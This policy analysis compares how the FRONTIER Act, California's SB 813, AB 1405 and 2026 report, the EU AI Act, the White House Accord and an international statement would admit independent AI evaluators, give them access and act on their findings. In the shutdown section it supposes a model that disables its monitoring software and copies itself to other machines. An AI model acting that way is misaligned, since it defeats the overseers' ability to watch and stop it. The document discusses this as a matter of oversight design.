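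The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the bill's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and said it could become part of a larger bill ready for a vote in December.

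Two other measures are political commitments and are not legally binding. President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nearly 30 countries support the joint statement on independent AI evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio, which cites Finland's foreign ministry.

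### Five questions about each measure

| Measure | Who is admitted | Who selects them | What they may see | Who receives their findings | What an adverse finding triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, and outside evaluators | The Commission picks the panel, and developers pick the evaluators | Documents the Commission obtains for the panel; "adequate" access for evaluators | The EU's AI Office and the developer | A panel alert can lead to an official evaluation, then limits on the model |
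| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | IVOs and registered auditors | The state approves them, and developers contract with them | What the developer agrees to show | The developer; each IVO also reports yearly to the state | No state power to halt a model |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Licensed IVOs | The state licenses them, and might also assign them | Enough for continuing assessment | State regulators, without redactions | An immediate shutdown order, if the danger is imminent |
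| FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVOs and compliance auditors | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs, and developers retain them | Unredacted records at any time, for IVOs | The Commerce Department and states that opt in | Referral within 72 hours if catastrophe is imminent, then possible suspension |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor | The developer | What the developer agrees to show | The developer | Nothing that a court could enforce |
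| Joint statement | Independent evaluators | Each country would decide | No right of access | No duty to report | No legal consequence |

Companies have more influence over who assesses them than the word "independent" suggests. The state may approve a list of evaluators, but under most of these measures the developer still chooses from the list and pays. California's report is the main exception, but it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the evaluators, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI observed, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions.

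### How the EU's two routes work

In the EU, the scientific panel and the evaluators whom developers hire take part in separate ways. The Commission appoints the panel's members for their expertise, and they must be independent of AI providers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission then decides whether to evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, and can demand access to the model and its source code. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require safeguards, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

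Developers that sign the Code agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip the outside test only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal while there are so few evaluators.

The Code also helps researchers who test models after release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with fewer safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These commitments are much closer to the safe harbour researchers have asked for than anything in the American measures. But each developer writes its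 own admission criteria, so it can still prefer well-known institutions.

Complaint rights cover more people but give them less power. Anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, which has to take the complaint into account but doesn't have to investigate it. A company that builds a developer's model into its own AI system can complain to the AI Office about that developer. Neither right gives the complainant access to the model or a say in the outcome.

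### What the FRONTIER Act would ask of verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would impose more duties on larger developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers, based on computing power, revenue and spending on AI over three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents |
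| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety framework and have a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain an IVO for continuing assessment |

A company has to meet both financial tests to reach a higher tier. A start-up that spent $15 billion on developing a model but earned only $40 million because it had barely begun selling would stay in the lowest tier, with no compulsory audit or IVO, though its model might be as dangerous as any on the market. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, praised California's report for treating heavy investment as enough to bring a developer under the rules, whatever its revenue.

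Compliance auditors would check whether a large developer followed its own framework, while an IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. That judgment depends partly on values. The bill would leave it largely to a private verifier, under rules open to public comment, and would reserve no place for the people who would bear the risk.

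The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is more careful about the verifier's incentives. It would require applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to submit a plan describing their methods, staff and subcontractors. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer had failed to make.

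This rule would give a verifier a strong reason to put bad news in writing. It could also make verifiers too cautious, since one that recommends every conceivable safeguard is well protected if anything goes wrong. The rule works best after a visible failure, because a lenient IVO keeps its client and its licence if nobody discovers a model's dangerous fault. Congress's audit office would report every year on how independent IVOs are, which might reveal leniency sooner.

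### How California's scheme changed

An early version of California's verification bill had a wider purpose. It would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone and she sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless she proved otherwise. CalMatters' summary of the final law includes no such presumption. Its removal matters to injured people because a verifier's approval would have helped the developer defend itself against them, and they would have had no say in choosing the verifier.

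In a later version, ordinary auditors would check whether a system met California's legal requirements. IVOs would check whether it went substantially beyond them and followed the best emerging practice, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which called IVOs "effectively super-auditors". Under the final law, the Government Operations Agency chooses IVOs and approves the way they work. AB 1405 deals with auditors separately. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an early draft as setting minimum standards for AI audits under any state law, so the registry could eventually cover auditors who look for discrimination as well as those who look for catastrophic risk.

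SB 813 also gives other stakeholders a way to contribute. The agency must set up working groups, ask for their views on standards and procedures, and report what it learns to the legislature. A patients' group or a union could take part without seeing a model or signing a confidentiality agreement. The working groups only advise, which puts them in the middle of Arnstein's ladder of participation, but they meet before the standards exist, when advice is easiest to use.

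The 2026 report proposes making this optional scheme compulsory. The state would set minimum standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests and assess developers continuously. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, says the IVOs would have to give regulators their full findings. Regulators could then read the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report on AI research. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and contractors and former employees would be protected when they report dangers, as current employees already are.

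### What four groups of letter-writers want

Four open letters from July to October 2026 show how differently people interested in AI oversight see the problem. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares them. Pielemeier wrote it for the Global Network Initiative, a human rights organisation he directs.

| Letter | Who organised it | Who signed it | What it emphasises |
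|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees of frontier AI companies, with help from two non-profits | 1,386 employees | The US government should buy time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* | The AI Evaluator Forum | More than 200 academics, evaluators and people from civil society | Evaluators need credible terms, which somebody should codify and enforce |
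| *Trust Needs Evidence* | Researchers at two American think tanks, Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations | 141 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments | Countries should be able to compare evaluations through shared standards |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* | A project led by the Global Network Initiative and an Indian university centre | 84 academics, civil society organisations and technical experts, mostly from outside the West | Oversight should be inclusive and based on rights |

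All four letters respond to the speed of AI development and call for independent oversight, but they differ on who should provide it. The employees appeal to a government that could slow the competition between their employers. The evaluators focus on the conditions of their own work, which matter to anyone who relies on their evaluations but don't determine what evaluators should look for. The human rights letter calls for the widest participation. It argues that assessments are more effective when companies, civil society, academics and technical experts develop the framework together, and that competition between companies and between countries is worsening existing inequalities.

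Industry is also divided. The 1,386 employees did not sign on behalf of their companies, and some may disagree with their employers. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo told a conference that both the large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party auditing. It is easier to agree on auditing in general than on whether the auditor can publish, or whether an unfavorable audit can stop a release.

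Pielemeier found few people who had signed more than one letter, and takes this as a sign of poor coordination. He has a stake in that conclusion because his organisation promotes cooperation between such groups and helped organise one of the letters. Signatures also don't measure public support, and people may have signed only one letter because nobody sent them the others. Still, lawmakers who consulted only the people behind one letter would hear about only some of the problems. The evaluators' conditions would lead them to write rules on access and editorial control, while the human rights letter would lead them to ask who helped design the assessment.

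### A few trusted experts or many participants?

People who want a small number of licensed evaluators have two good reasons. A licence lets a public authority check an evaluator's skill and security before a developer has to reveal dangerous information. The authority can also revoke the licence if the evaluator does bad work, a penalty it can't impose on an unlicensed researcher who tests a model at home.

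California's previous expert report, from June 2025, argued for much wider participation than the 2026 recommendations, which focus mainly on licensed IVOs. According to ZDNet Korea's *무산된 SB 1047, 부활하나*, the report said that thousands of people with different backgrounds could take part in third-party evaluation, giving it a broader scope and more perspectives than a company's own staff could offer. The report recommended a safe harbour for these evaluators and a system for people harmed by AI to report the harm.

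The two reports are compatible in principle, since a state could license the few organisations that see secret training records and also protect anyone who tests a public model. But officials may start to treat licensed evaluators as the only reliable ones. If a volunteer finds a serious fault in a model that an IVO has approved, the regulator may assume that the volunteer made a mistake. A law could guard against this by requiring the regulator to answer credible evidence from any source and to ask the IVO to respond to it.

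The people who design these schemes form a small circle. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed advice on how to implement SB 53. One contributor has since joined California's emergency services office, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. The contributor who joined Anthropic, Tino Cuéllar, is the executive who welcomed the 2026 recommendations on the company's behalf. The non-profit Fathom sponsored SB 813, says that it developed the IVO model, and has supported both the FRONTIER Act and California's report. These people disclose their positions, and experts in a new field often know one another. But repeated praise for IVOs from the same few organisations is weaker support than praise from people who reached the idea independently.

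Narrow participation also affects which harms are considered. California's 2026 report deals only with catastrophic risk, so it leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. Its co-authors told CalMatters that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophes would make it easier to evaluate models for other harms later. Others could reuse its licences, secure rooms and contracts. But an expert in biological weapons cannot simply move on to testing for discrimination, so an IVO that hires only such experts will not be ready for that work.

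### Voluntary access or a legal right?

A legal right of access would stop a developer from turning away an evaluator whose last report embarrassed it. The Institute for Law & AI argues that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient". It wants mandatory incident reporting, the power to investigate and a better view of how companies use models internally. In a spring 2026 survey by the Carnegie Endowment, about three in four Californians said the government should require tests of advanced models.

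The drawback of compulsion is minimal compliance. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that it can deprive assessors of "the buy-in they need to make deeper changes in companies". He and his colleagues recommend in their guidelines that audits examine incentives inside a company as well as its technology. For example, suppose managers get a bonus for releasing models on time. An auditor with a legal right to the test results would receive them, but an engineer who supported the audit might also explain which tests her team had dropped to meet the deadline.

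Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries more that companies will test for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. A company testing for show picks a question likely to make it look good and publishes the answer. A law can limit such choices by setting the question, the evaluator's access and who receives the result.

Both warnings are plausible, though neither Bauer-Kahan nor O'Shaughnessy compares compulsory and voluntary evaluation at frontier developers. Evaluation done for show is the more serious problem, because the developer need not reveal anything that matters. If a developer does only the legal minimum, it must still show evaluators whatever the law specifies, so a well-written law limits the damage. The better arrangement is therefore a legal minimum with room for voluntary work. Developers could still invite evaluators such as METR to study questions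 that no statute anticipated.

The minimum should include more than a list of tests, because developers would learn to pass them and the list would soon be out of date. The FRONTIER Act lets IVOs propose their own methods, requires them to keep those methods up to date, and makes obsolete methods a reason to revoke a licence. SB 53 leaves more to the companies. Singer and colleagues call its approach "trust but verify": developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. This suits a period when nobody knows which practices work best. But a developer can comply fully with a weak framework it designed itself, which is why California's 2026 report recommends that the state write the baseline.

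### Advice or the power to halt?

None of these measures would let an outside evaluator stop a model. They differ in how quickly an evaluator's findings reach someone who can stop it. Suppose an outside evaluator working inside a developer discovers that a model has disabled the software that monitors it and is copying itself to other machines, but the developer's managers think they can fix the problem without turning the model off.

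- **Under the White House Accord**, the evaluator can advise the managers, who decide. It could warn the public only if its contract allowed this.
- **Under California's present law**, the developer may have to report the event, but the state cannot order it to turn the model off.
- **Under the EU AI Act**, the scientific panel could send an alert if it learned of the problem, and the Commission could investigate and eventually restrict the model. If the model was an internal prototype, the developer might argue that the Act did not apply.
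- **Under California's proposals**, the evaluator would give regulators its full findings. Officials could order a shutdown that day if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime.
- **Under the FRONTIER Act**, once a licensed IVO determined that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without first giving the developer a chance to fix the problem if there was no time.

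There are good reasons to give officials the final power. An evaluator can misread a result, and a shutdown may cut off hospitals and businesses that did nothing wrong. An elected government has to answer for that decision in a way a private organisation doesn't. California's report would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and to lift the order once the danger passes. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate each case and update its safety guidance. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of justifying an order on the Secretary and lets the developer appeal. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger.

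A serious risk of losing human control would meet the California proposal's threshold, while the FRONTIER Act would require a present or impending risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The July attack on Hugging Face might have met the first threshold but probably not the second, since it injured nobody and caused limited damage. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules are broader than its emergency powers. They count loss of control as a critical incident even if nobody is injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack.

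Fathom (2026) supports the bill but also thinks it would let the government act too late. It wants officials to be able to push companies to close known gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, says California's report does propose a power to require corrective action. This power may prove more useful than the shutdown order. Most adverse findings will concern a weak monitor or a safeguard that fails one time in ten, and no sensible official would shut down a widely used model for that. If officials have no other option, they will usually do nothing, and developers will have little reason to respond to such findings.

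An order also has to be technically possible to carry out. A developer ordered to shut down an open model, for example, cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required a "kill switch" for certain models, and his own agency now recommends that developers demonstrate they can shut their models down. Outsiders could be especially useful in preparing for a shutdown. An independent evaluator could run a drill to find out how long it takes and whether copies keep running elsewhere, and a hospital that uses the model could say what it would need if the model were shut down without notice.

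### Who would make the rules?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 813 might survive because it places its duties mainly on a state agency and on IVOs, but California could not then adopt its 2026 report's proposal to require developers to use those IVOs.

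A single national rule would spare developers from several similar audits and use scarce evaluators more efficiently. But a weak federal decision would apply everywhere, and an evaluator rejected by federal officials would have no other government to persuade. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and could enforce the penalties, which would keep some outside pressure on federal officials. States would also keep their powers over companies that use AI and over the protection of minors. Affected communities may therefore still have more influence in state capitals than in Washington, because state legislators deal with the harms these communities know best.

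People outside the United States would have no formal role under either American scheme. The joint statement is partly an attempt to change that. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, thinks a group of mid-sized countries could work with California and use their combined economic weight to make the largest developers follow its guidelines. O'Shaughnessy doubts that an international system for evaluating commercial AI can work until the United States has a domestic one. Both could be right. Countries that buy a lot of AI services can set conditions for entering their markets, but evaluators still need access to offices and computer systems that are mostly in the United States.
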